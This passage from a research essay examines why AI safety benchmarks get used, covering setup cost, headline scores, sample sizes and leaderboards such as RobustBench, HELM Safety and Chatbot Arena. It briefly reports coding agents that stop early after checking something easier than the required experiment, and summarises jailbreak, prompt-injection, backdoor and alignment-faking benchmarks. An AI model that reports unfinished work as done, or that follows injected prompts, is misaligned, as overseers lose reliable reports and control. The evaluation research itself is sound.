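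Testing the safety of AI agents need not be expensive. *PiSAs* (2026) tests whether AI agents that serve several people handle private information appropriately. Each run of a scenario cost $0.24 on average, including grading. The full set of single-agent experiments cost $182, and the most expensive setup, in which a coordinator directs several agents, cost $876. A university group could afford to run these experiments once, but perhaps not thirty times.

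### SWE-bench was hard to run and popular anyway

Almost every leading developer reports a score on SWE-bench even though it is hard to run, which suggests that convenience does not decide uptake. Each problem needs its own isolated copy of a codebase, with the right versions of everything that code depends on. All Hands AI, which develops a coding agent, originally needed several days to run 300 problems, which *Evaluation of LLMs as Coding Agents on SWE-Bench (at 30x Speed!)* describes as a major obstacle to improving the agent. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with the infrastructure.

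Users found ways to reduce the inconvenience. All Hands AI built a cloud system that ran the test at least 30 times faster. Epoch AI rebuilt the environments, shrinking those for SWE-bench Verified from 189 gigabytes to 30. It published them for anyone to use and cut a full run to about an hour on one large machine. Kapoor and colleagues used a version with only 50 problems. Setup can still be slow by other routes. The instructions in the UK AI Security Institute's *SWE-bench Verified* allow up to several hours and about 280 gigabytes for the first run.

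In this case, the benchmark became popular before much of what makes it easy to run was added. A researcher who looked only at the present might conclude that good tools had made it popular. The same problem affects any study that measures ease of running years after release.

AI companies were competing to sell models that could do the task in SWE-bench, an incentive most benchmarks lack. BBQ shows on a smaller scale that a safety benchmark can also stay in use despite being hard to set up. It took Anthropic a week of engineering, and the company still reports results on it. BIG-bench was hard to set up too, but BBQ gave Anthropic a specific measurement it wanted, and the company had an in-house expert to help. BIG-bench's 204 tasks ran slowly, and Anthropic didn't know which ones it needed.

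### What coding agents change

Coding agents can now do much of the installation and can routinely fix the faults that delayed Chu and colleagues. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research from its code. Princeton University's *HAL* declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Anthropic's coding tool than with the previous software.

Agents did worse on a harder test, *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which gave them 10 to 60 minutes to set up code from a published paper on a bare machine, without the ready-made software containers that usually simplify the job. The best of five models, GPT-5.3-Codex, set up the code for 26 of the 51 papers, and the worst did so for 4. Some tasks involved building an operating-system kernel, which no ordinary safety benchmark requires, and newer models have since come out, so the success rate on a typical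 safety benchmark today is probably higher than 51%.

The way the agents failed matters more than the pass rate. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own, often after checking something easier than the experiment it was supposed to run. An installation that crashes wastes some of a benchmark user's time, but one that only seems to work can lead them to publish a wrong number, much as the bias score of 0 nearly misled Anthropic.

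Checking is therefore the part of setup that remains expensive, because someone has to pay for repeated runs however fast an AI agent writes the code. Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* gives agents instructions for converting an existing benchmark to a common format. After writing the code, the contributor has to show that the reference solutions get full marks, then run the same agent and model several times on both the original and the new version. The two sets of scores must overlap: 41, 44 and 45 on the original would match 45, 47 and 48 on the new version, but not 46, 47 and 48.

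In 2025, volunteers took five weeks to add a benchmark to Abbas and colleagues' collection. The team wanted results within 5% of the published ones, but to limit the expense they often checked only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 would buy. Mismatches were fairly common because benchmark authors hadn't published their exact settings. A coding agent can quickly try several settings, but it can't recover the original if nobody wrote it down.

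Matching the original also doesn't show that the original was sound. Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest tasks from more than 30 agent benchmarks, after an automated check had already removed many faulty ones. The reviewers still rejected about a third as broken. In one rejected task, a correct solution failed because the grader required exact wording that wasn't in the instructions.

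### Whether ease still separates benchmarks

When setup is cheaper, the cost of each run matters more. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before they built shared software for the job, a single agent benchmark could take a person-week to set up. At $50 an hour, that is $2,000. If the multiple-choice test needed the same week, a first run on Opus would cost $2,003 in total, and the agent test would cost $2,480, about a quarter more. Without the labour, the costs are $3 and $480. A large company would hardly notice the $477 difference, but it would matter to a student who has to pay it thirty times.

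Ease of running should therefore still affect whether researchers choose a question set or an agent test, and whether they choose a benchmark graded automatically or by experts. It should matter less and less between two question sets, since an AI agent can install either one and both cost a few dollars to run. Most safety benchmarks are in the cheaper group, since most of those Yu and colleagues reviewed mainly count responses that pass or fail. Convenience may have helped some of these benchmarks in 2022, when a broken script could take a researcher an afternoon to fix, but it can't explain much of the difference in their use now.

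Simple setup also makes it easier to do without public benchmarks. In 2023, Anthropic was already using models to write new multiple-choice evaluations in minutes, though people still had to check them. A researcher who can install any of 200 safety benchmarks in an afternoon can also write one that fits the project better. A benchmark maker gains little from making a benchmark easy to use if the alternatives have become just as easy.

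## A single headline score

An abstract or launch announcement that reports benchmark results has room for perhaps one number per benchmark. Wei, Hendrycks and Woodside all advise benchmark makers to provide a single number. This could mean using only one kind of task, using only one metric (a rule that turns responses into a score), or averaging many results into one figure. Popular benchmarks combine these approaches differently.

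| Benchmark | Tasks | Metrics | Overall number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | One: questions about social groups | Accuracy and a bias score | None |
| MMLU | 57 exam subjects | Accuracy | Average accuracy |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks | Accuracy and related measures | Average of the task scores |
| HELM, first version | 16 core scenarios | Seven kinds | Average win rate against other models |

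A benchmark's breadth doesn't determine whether it has a headline score, since the broad MMLU has one and the narrow BBQ doesn't. When researchers disagree about headline scores, they disagree mostly about averaging.

### The argument for one number

In the Center for AI Safety essay, Hendrycks and Woodside argue for averaging the scores from a benchmark's parts into one number. Some researchers resist this when the parts measure different things. Hendrycks and Woodside call keeping the scores separate "a very bad idea", because a researcher may not want to report eight numbers and nobody can keep a dozen slightly different ones in mind. Wei says he can't think of a great eval that lacks a single-number metric.

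The number also has to make sense to someone who doesn't know the benchmark. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend a metric that the field already uses, such as accuracy, which has a ceiling of 100% and a floor at the score for random guessing. Cross-entropy loss measures how improbable a model found the right answers, but few people could explain what a loss of 1.8 means, and a reader can't tell how much lower it could go. Hendrycks and Woodside also want early scores to be low, because researchers who see a model at 90% will assume there is little left to do. If necessary, the benchmark's makers should remove the parts that models can already do.

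That last piece of advice creates a problem for safety benchmarks. If the makers remove every harmful request that current models refuse, the test becomes harder and more interesting to work on, but the score no longer estimates how often a model complies with an ordinary harmful request.

### The first version of HELM

Wei gives the first version of HELM as an example of a benchmark that got this wrong, calling it a great effort with "way too many metrics and subsets". *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) used 16 core scenarios, such as question answering and summarisation, and seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric, and added another 26 specialised scenarios.

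They chose to report all these numbers because, they argue, when a benchmark puts accuracy first, researchers treat other values as secondary and overlook the trade-offs. One result supports this. A large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 72.6% on questions about stories, the third-best result, but 38.9% when they altered the text, for example by adding typos.

Such surprises were uncommon because robustness and fairness correlated strongly with accuracy. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a smaller version, calls the original "quite heavyweight" and cites these correlations as the reason for dropping both metrics.

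HELM is weaker evidence for a headline score than Wei suggests, because it had one. As *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) explains, HELM ranked models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the core scenarios. This number depends on which other models are included. A model that beats one of its two rivals has a win rate of 50%. If Stanford adds two weaker models, the rate rises to 75%, although the first model's answers haven't changed. Testing HELM's 30 models also cost $38,001 in fees and took about 19,500 hours on graphics processors. Wei gives no figures for HELM's use, so the expense and computing time may have put people off as much as the metrics did.

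### How many questions a score needs

A headline score is of little use if the gap between two models' scores could be due to chance. Hendrycks and Woodside want a benchmark to detect a one-point improvement reliably, which they say usually takes at least a few thousand questions. Wei suggests at least 1,000. How many are enough depends on how researchers compare the models.

Suppose two models each get about half their answers right, and researchers score them independently on n questions each. The scores will vary with the luck of which questions came up. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(2p(1 − p)/n) for the gap between the scores, where p is the share of right answers. By convention, a gap is significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a gap of δ, the required number of questions is

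n = 1.96² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, n is about 19,200.

The researchers need far fewer questions if both models answer the same ones, because neither can benefit from an easier set. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If d is the share of such questions, then

n = 1.96² × (d − δ²) / δ²

With d = 0.10, n is about 3,800. The models then disagree on about 380 questions, and a one-point gap means one model answers roughly 210 of them correctly and the other 170.

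At these sizes, researchers will miss a real one-point gap half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below one point as above it. To detect it 80% of the time, they must replace 1.96 with 2.80, which roughly doubles the requirements to 39,200 and 7,800. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a general version of this formula. In its worked example, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point gap 80% of the time, so it recommends at least 1,000 questions for new evals. On the same assumptions, detecting a one-point gap would take about 8,700.

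| Questions | Smallest significant gap, scored independently | Same questions, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 198 (GPQA-Diamond) | 9.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 3,000 | 2.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 19,200 | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |

"A few thousand" is therefore about right for a researcher who has both models' answers to every question, provided the models mostly agree and the researcher accepts a 50% chance of missing the gap. Someone who has only the totals from two companies' release reports can't do the paired calculation and would need closer to 19,200 questions.

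Related questions also add less precision than unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and Miller found that its standard error was three times the simple estimate, equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. BBQ's 58,492 questions come from templates, so it probably has a similar problem. Researchers can partly compensate for a small benchmark by repeating its questions. For a test with 198 questions, Miller estimates that having a model answer each one ten times instead of once cuts the smallest gap that researchers can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5, but makes the run ten times as expensive.

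Precision doesn't seem to have much influence on uptake, however, since people quote scores even when they are imprecise. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, yet Zhu and colleagues found scores on it for 61 models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five existing benchmarks into a safety suite, and three of the five had fewer than 500 prompts. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

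### Several tasks under one average

Breadth may help a benchmark's uptake. Ott and colleagues compared popular and unpopular datasets and found that some popular ones had as many as eight sub-benchmarks, while all 20 unpopular ones had just one. This is weak evidence because the p-value of 0.015 isn't corrected for the number of attributes they examined. They reason that a suite covers more abilities and takes longer to saturate. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are too close to the ceiling to separate models.

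Ott and colleagues advise against combining results into one number, but their count of sub-benchmarks is not evidence against the single score that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend. The count measures how many tasks a dataset has, not how its makers report the results. SuperGLUE, their example of a benchmark with many parts, has an average score.

*SuperGLUE* is evidence that a benchmark can combine several tasks into one headline score and be widely used. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) chose eight tasks for it, including answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. They averaged the metrics within any task that had two, then averaged the eight task scores. They weighted the tasks equally because they lacked a "fair criterion" for weighting them differently. According to Wei, nearly every language-processing paper of the period used SuperGLUE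 or its predecessor GLUE, which also had an average score.

SuperGLUE reconciles the two sides' views on uptake, but it doesn't answer the objections to averaging. GLUE became saturated despite having nine tasks. Within little more than a year, the best system scored 88.4, above the human score of 87.1. Wei says researchers stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE because it had become hard to show big gains on them.

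The ranking can also depend on the kind of average. Suppose one model scores 95 and 55 on two tasks and another scores 74 on both. The first model has the higher ordinary average, 75 to 74. The geometric mean, here the square root of the two scores multiplied together, penalises uneven results and puts the first model behind, 72 to 74. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated SuperGLUE's leaderboard with geometric and harmonic means, and the human entry moved from third place to first.

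An average is least misleading when models that do well on one task tend to do well on the others. The metrics that HELM Lite dropped followed this pattern. Scores on safety tests often don't rise together, because a model can get safer on one test by being less useful on another.

### Pass rates and safety averages

Most safety benchmarks have a simple metric, since 79% of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely mainly or wholly on a pass rate. Some may report this rate for each type of harm without averaging, so 79% only roughly indicates how many have a headline score. Still, if about four in five have a pass rate and at most one in ten gets used, a pass rate can't distinguish the used ones from the rest. A benchmark also doesn't need a single metric to be used, since BBQ has two and is among the safety tests that companies report most often.

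A pass rate treats every failure as equally bad. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for their levels. A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, a difference of about ten points. But sexual content made up 5.93% of real queries and hateful content 0.14%. Multiplying gives about 900 unrefused sexual requests per 100,000 queries and 7 hateful ones, a ratio of roughly 130 to 1. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but this is what its formula gives.)

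Comparing scores across benchmarks is risky even when the metrics have the same name. Solanke found that "safety score" means never leaking forbidden information in one benchmark, an equally weighted measure of safety for particular users in another, and a weighted medical score in a third. A high refusal rate is good when requests are harmful but bad when they are harmless. Some makers weight all parts of an overall score equally, while others weight them by subject or by difficulty. Solanke hasn't counted how often such clashes occur across the whole catalogue.

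HELM Safety's headline score is the plain average of five safety benchmarks, and at least one outside organization has used it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the average for six leading models, along with the five individual scores. The last column here is the average of the four scores other than HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

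| Model | HELM Safety average | HarmBench | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Nearly all the variation among these models comes from HarmBench, one of the five benchmarks, and averaging shrinks its spread of 58 points to 14. A reader who saw only Grok-4's average of 0.84 would not guess that it did badly on most of HarmBench.

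Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found the same pattern across 81 models. On three of the suite's four sets of harmful prompts, models passed 92–94% of the items on average, compared with 67% on HarmBench. They then tested whether HarmBench measures one thing. Of the 398 items they analysed, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 put the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. They fitted statistical models to some of the results and used them to predict the rest. A statistical model with a separate trait for each type of request had a prediction error of 0.258, where 0 would be perfect, compared with 0.322 for the best one with a single tendency to refuse. A low HarmBench score might therefore mean that a model helps with crimes, recites copyrighted text, or does some of both.

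### Scoring safety and helpfulness together

A model that refuses every request is useless, but it gets a perfect score on any benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests. Including some harmless requests helps, but not much if all the results are averaged into one score. One of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety is *XSTest* (2023), which tests whether models refuse too much, and 250 of XSTest's 450 prompts are harmless. A model that answered BBQ's multiple-choice questions as well as DeepSeek R1 does and refused everything else would score 0.97 on BBQ, about 0.44 on XSTest and 1.00 on the other three benchmarks. Its average would be 0.88, higher than that of DeepSeek R1 or Grok-4.

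Real models have a milder form of this problem. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and how often they refused harmless questions that sound risky. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of these questions.

A benchmark can report separate scores for usefulness and harm, as MACHIAVELLI does for agents in text-based games. It can also use a single score that a model can't raise by refusing. *NESSiE* (Bertram and Geiping, 2026) does this with pairs of requests under the same instructions. In one kind of test, a model passes a case only if it gives a secret keyword to an authorised user and withholds it from everyone else.

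A model that always refuses would score 100% for safety, 0% for helpfulness and 0% on this joint score, but an average would give it 50%. The joint score and the average also differ for real models. Qwen3 VL 32B was helpful in 99.7% of cases and safe in 62.7%, an average of 81%, but it was both in only 62.4%.

NESSiE follows much of Hendrycks and Woodside's advice. It has one main number with a clear floor and ceiling, and a simple program can grade the answers by keyword. But it has only 41 test cases, so each is worth 2.4 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 95.2% when the paper came out. Bertram and Geiping intended it as a minimum standard, so high scores don't defeat its purpose, but they leave other researchers little room to improve on them.

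Separate scores have an advantage when another model has to do the grading. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two such judges and found that their ratings correlated at 0.990 on needless refusals but only 0.356 on whether borderline responses were harmful. Separate scores let readers see which result to trust, whereas a joint score would mix the reliable judgements with the unreliable ones.

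It is too early to say whether joint scoring attracts users, because NESSiE only came out in February 2026. Solanke cites it approvingly as a case where the choice of metric changes the conclusion, but a citation doesn't show that anyone outside has run the test. XSTest has had more use as part of a larger suite, which Stanford has run on dozens of models. However, XSTest's harmless prompts count for only about a ninth of that suite's headline score.

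## Public leaderboards, competitions and prizes

Benchmark makers can use a headline score to run a leaderboard or competition, as well as reporting it in a paper. The makers of the ten-question medicine test, for example, could keep a public leaderboard and add new models as they come out. They could also hold a competition that gives entrants a month to train the highest-scoring model. Or a charity could award the makers $50,000 for writing a good test. Leaderboards and competitions reward people for using a benchmark, while such a prize rewards the people who made it.

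A leaderboard could raise uptake by offering recognition and saving work. A team in first place can mention its rank in its abstract. A researcher who wants to compare a new method with ten older ones needs one run instead of eleven if the ten scores are already on the page. Those scores are comparable only if everybody used the same settings, so a useful leaderboard also fixes a protocol. Some organisers run the test on entrants' models themselves, which spares entrants most of the setup and computing.

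A competition offers recognition and a protocol, but its results table starts to go out of date after the deadline. A prize for benchmark makers could help users only indirectly, if its rules favour tests that are easy to run.

### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small to alter what an image shows but that still make the classifier mislabel it. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced the leaderboard in *RobustBench* (2020), more than 3,000 papers on the subject already existed, and it was often unclear which defences worked.

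A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers attack the classifier and count the images it still labels correctly. A weak attack causes fewer errors, so researchers who chose their own attack could easily report an inflated score without meaning to.

RobustBench uses the same images, perturbation limit and attack for all defences. On its main leaderboard, an attacker may change each colour value in a pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The standard attack, AutoAttack, runs four methods in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. One defence had a robust accuracy of 52.4% in its own paper and 18.5% under AutoAttack.

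Researchers who want a new defence listed must have a public paper and share the trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers temporarily accept researchers' own AutoAttack scores, but mark them "unverified" and may delete them if the researchers never share the model. They exclude classifiers that behave randomly, run an optimisation procedure for each prediction, or lack usable gradients (the information most attacks use to find a harmful change). Such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust.

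Outsiders can also submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard then shows the lower score next to the standard one. The organisers ran a stronger attack on the defence that had scored 18.5%, giving one of AutoAttack's four methods 30 attempts instead of one, and the score fell to 7.4%.

By 2021 RobustBench had 127 entries on seven leaderboards, including 63 on the main one. Its software let researchers load more than 80 of the ranked models with two lines of code. This gave attack designers a reason to use RobustBench too, since they could test a new attack on dozens of defences without rebuilding each one.

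Earlier projects had tried to do the same job as RobustBench. Contests at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 identified the best defences at the time and then ended. A website called RobustML collected authors' claims and relied on the community to test them, but Croce and colleagues say this didn't happen often enough. RobustML and RobustBench served much the same researchers, so RobustBench's greater success suggests that it matters a lot whether the organisers do the testing. This is only one comparison, though, and it comes from RobustBench's makers.

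*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes RobustBench but reports that its evaluation method, AutoAttack, dominated most recent evaluations in the field. The paper argues that perturbations of 8 steps out of 255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch almost all the altered images. The main leaderboard still used that limit for its top entries in 2024. Changing a setting that dozens of results share would make all of them useless as baselines.

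### How long the activity lasted

The model list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software shows how use of the main leaderboard changed. The list includes 75 defended models, each labelled with a year, but omits a few that appear on the website.

| Year in the model's label | Models | Separate projects | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 5 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 21 | 16 | 65.9% |
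| 2021 | 25 | 10 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 10 | 5 | 65.8% |
| 2023 | 7 | 5 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 73.7% |

The organisers collected many of the early models from existing papers, so entries from 2019 and much of 2020 are weak evidence of uptake. The 49 models from 2021 onwards are better evidence. Going by first author, 43 of them, from 22 projects, came from outside the RobustBench team. These researchers treated the benchmark as a target, training models to resist the perturbations the leaderboard tests.

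The number of projects fell by half after 2021 and then held at four or five a year. The best score kept rising, so researchers had not run out of room to improve. Many of them may have moved on to language models. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, showed no changes to the code since March. Even so, five years is a long life for a safety benchmark, since most makers stop updating theirs at publication.

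### Leaderboards for language-model safety

Outsiders play a much smaller part in leaderboards that rank language models by safety. Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety with 24 models they chose for their prominence on capability benchmarks, and Stanford ran all the tests. By version 1.17, the results covered 81 models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page.

Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard saved each new user from having to discover a grading problem separately. The benchmark needs a second model to grade most of the answers, and some graders refuse to read harmful text. In the worst case Stanford found, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of another model's responses. Stanford tried several graders and chose two, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

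But an organiser's protocol can differ from the original benchmark's. HarmBench was designed to wrap its harmful requests in 16 kinds of attack, while the main score on Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard comes from making the requests directly. The leaderboard's HarmBench scores therefore come from an easier test than the one HarmBench's makers designed. When Stanford added one kind of attack for nine of the models, their scores fell by 26% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 0.98 to 0.88 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.63 to 0.28.

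HELM Safety also depended on Stanford to keep going. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked up scores for eight companies' models and found none for those from Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Stanford CRFM then ended new evaluations on 1 June 2026 under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers still maintain the code and the old results remain online, but nobody can use the leaderboard to compare models released since then.

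MASK tests whether a model will lie under pressure by comparing what it says with what it appears to believe. Scale AI, a data company that made MASK with the Center for AI Safety, runs the leaderboard's tests itself. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes Scale's leaderboards as privately curated, meaning that Scale hides at least part of the evaluation. Hidden questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't reproduce the scores or run the same test on a model that Scale has left out.

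AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on their responses to hazardous requests. MLCommons keeps the official test prompts private and does the official grading. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which has 96 authors, describes an earlier version. The size of the consortium makes uptake harder to measure, because many of the people most likely to use the benchmark helped to make it.

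For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. Companies had previously tended to compare a model's safeguards only with those of its predecessor, so buyers couldn't tell which company's safeguards were better.

These projects all produce scores without anyone else having to run the benchmark. Even on HELM Safety, one group scored all 81 models with its own suite. Outside use consists of quoting the scores, as the Future of Life Institute did.

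The incentive to compete is also weaker on safety leaderboards for frontier language models than on RobustBench, where a university group can train an image classifier, submit it and come first. Hardly any university groups can train a frontier language model, so perhaps a dozen companies could win, and they may prefer not to be ranked. A leaderboard for defences that researchers add to an open model would have many more possible entrants.

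### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Companies compete on some leaderboards, and Chatbot Arena, a general ranking of chatbots, shows what can go wrong when they do. Visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the site converts the votes into scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

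Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose that all 27 versions have a true score of 1,200 and that random variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will then average about 1,220, so the developer gains about 20 points by luck.

In their published reply, Arena's operators accept that private testing raises scores but say the effect is small and temporary. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. They also deny favouritism, saying that any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for. They nevertheless promised that if the site had tested more than ten versions in parallel before release, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

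New votes can correct for luck, but not for a company entering a different model from the one it releases. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. Willison was still disappointed that Arena's first response to Singh and colleagues skipped what he considered the main problem, the incentive for companies to submit dozens of models and hide all the scores but one.

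Heavy use of the site also gives a developer training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a related test. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a model, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but training on real Arena prompts probably helps at least somewhat.

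One disagreement, over open models' share of the contests, is mostly about definitions. Arena says these models received 40.9% and that the paper puts their share at under 9%. But the paper's figure covers only fully open-source models. It lists another 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers may withhold the training data or code. The two categories total 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

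Arena and its critics both have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought Arena was showing one of them too rarely. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to testing a few private versions at a time, perhaps three.

If a company privately tested 27 versions of a model on a safety leaderboard and published only the best score, a count of runs would show far more use than a single test would, but the published score would be less informative. RobustBench's rules prevent one form of this because the organisers hold the model they rank, but a researcher can still train 27 models and submit the best.

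### Competitions and the SafeBench prize

There is little evidence that competitions increase uptake. Among the datasets that Ott and colleagues compared, the popular ones were no more likely than the others to have been part of a competition.

Safety competitions often produce a benchmark instead of promoting an existing one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition in which people attacked agents built on 22 frontier models. Entrants made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts, more than 60,000 of which got an agent to break its rules. The organisers turned the successful attacks into a new benchmark, and nearly every attack in it worked against every agent they tested. CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, has since partnered with the security company Gray Swan on a similar competition. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale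 Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI values these events as a way to see how secure systems are under pressure. They can serve that purpose even if nobody later uses the results as a benchmark.

The Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a prize for making benchmarks, in March 2024 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Under the rules, entrants had to make their code and data public unless the benchmark dealt with a dangerous capability. They also had to separate safety clearly from general ability.

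The prize received nearly one hundred entries in eleven months, a large number for a field in which Solanke's catalogue lists 195 benchmarks over eight years. But the prize didn't necessarily cause people to write those entries, because any benchmark released after the launch date was eligible, including one its makers would have written anyway.

The Center for AI Safety announced eight winners of a competition for AI safety benchmarks in its April 2025 newsletter issue, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. The judges considered how clearly each entry assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate.

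| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Solving 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Resisting prompt injection while using tools |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Vulnerability to hidden triggers planted in a model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting 40 critical flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Resisting jailbreaks that use text and images |
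| Poser | $20,000 | Methods for detecting a model that only pretends to be aligned |
| SAD | $20,000 | A model's knowledge of itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding errors in biology lab protocols |

If experts can recognise a benchmark that people will use, these eight winners should have been used more than most, and there are some signs that they were. xAI's model card for Grok 4, published in August 2025, four months after the award, included results on three of the eight (Cybench, AgentDojo and BioLP-bench). By comparison, only about one in ten datasets in the survey by Röttger and colleagues appeared in any release.

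However, the comparison overstates the judges' success. Cybench already had prominent users before it won, including Anthropic and the American and British AI safety institutes, so its prize partly recognised existing uptake. The choice of benchmarks for Grok 4 wasn't independent of the judging either. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was one of the four judges listed on its winners page and was also an adviser to xAI.

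A fair test of the judges' foresight would track the ninety or so losing entries as well as the winners, and count use by organisations with no connection to the judges. It would also need to separate their foresight from the effect of the award, since $50,000 and a public announcement could themselves attract users. The judges' scores would help by identifying the entries that narrowly won or narrowly missed a prize. If both groups ended up with about the same number of users, the award probably had little effect.

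### Whether a leaderboard brings users or follows them

The case for leaderboards rests mainly on Ott and colleagues' finding that 35% of popular datasets had a dedicated leaderboard and no unpopular dataset did. The history of RobustBench suggests that researchers' interest can come before a leaderboard, which could explain this finding even if leaderboards have no effect. Its organisers began with the kinds of perturbation that researchers already studied most, and planned to add others once they became widely accepted. Stanford likewise built HELM Safety from existing benchmarks, chosen partly from a survey of the field.

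A leaderboard may also just be a sign that a project is well funded. A group that can afford to test 81 language models can probably also afford good documentation and conference travel, which might attract users even without a leaderboard. A benchmark can also benefit from a ranking without running its own, as TruthfulQA did when it became part of a general leaderboard.

RobustBench is still decent evidence of some causal effect. Popularity alone can't explain why it kept attracting entries while RobustML struggled to get evaluations for the same kind of defence. RobustBench's organisers ran the attack themselves, so researchers could get credit for a defence without waiting for a volunteer to try to break it.

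The closure of a leaderboard site could be a better test of whether leaderboards increase benchmark use than the launch of a leaderboard. Organisers choose which benchmarks to rank, and they tend to choose ones that are already doing well. When a site that hosts many rankings shuts down, every benchmark on it loses its ranking, popular or not. This happened in July 2025, when Meta closed Papers With Code, which Ott and colleagues had recommended to benchmark makers.

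If leaderboards attract users, benchmarks ranked only on Papers With Code should have lost users faster after the site closed than benchmarks of similar age and popularity that had their own leaderboards. If use of both groups continued as before, the rankings probably just reflected popularity. Researchers would need to measure use by counting new papers that report results on each benchmark, not citations.

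## Compatibility with common models and evaluation software

A benchmark can be hard to run even if it is compatible with the models and software that researchers already use. SWE-bench was awkward to set up, but it works with any language model that can edit code. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, measures how safely a simulated robot learns to reach a goal. A researcher who works on chatbots would have no suitable model to test on it, even if it were easy to install.

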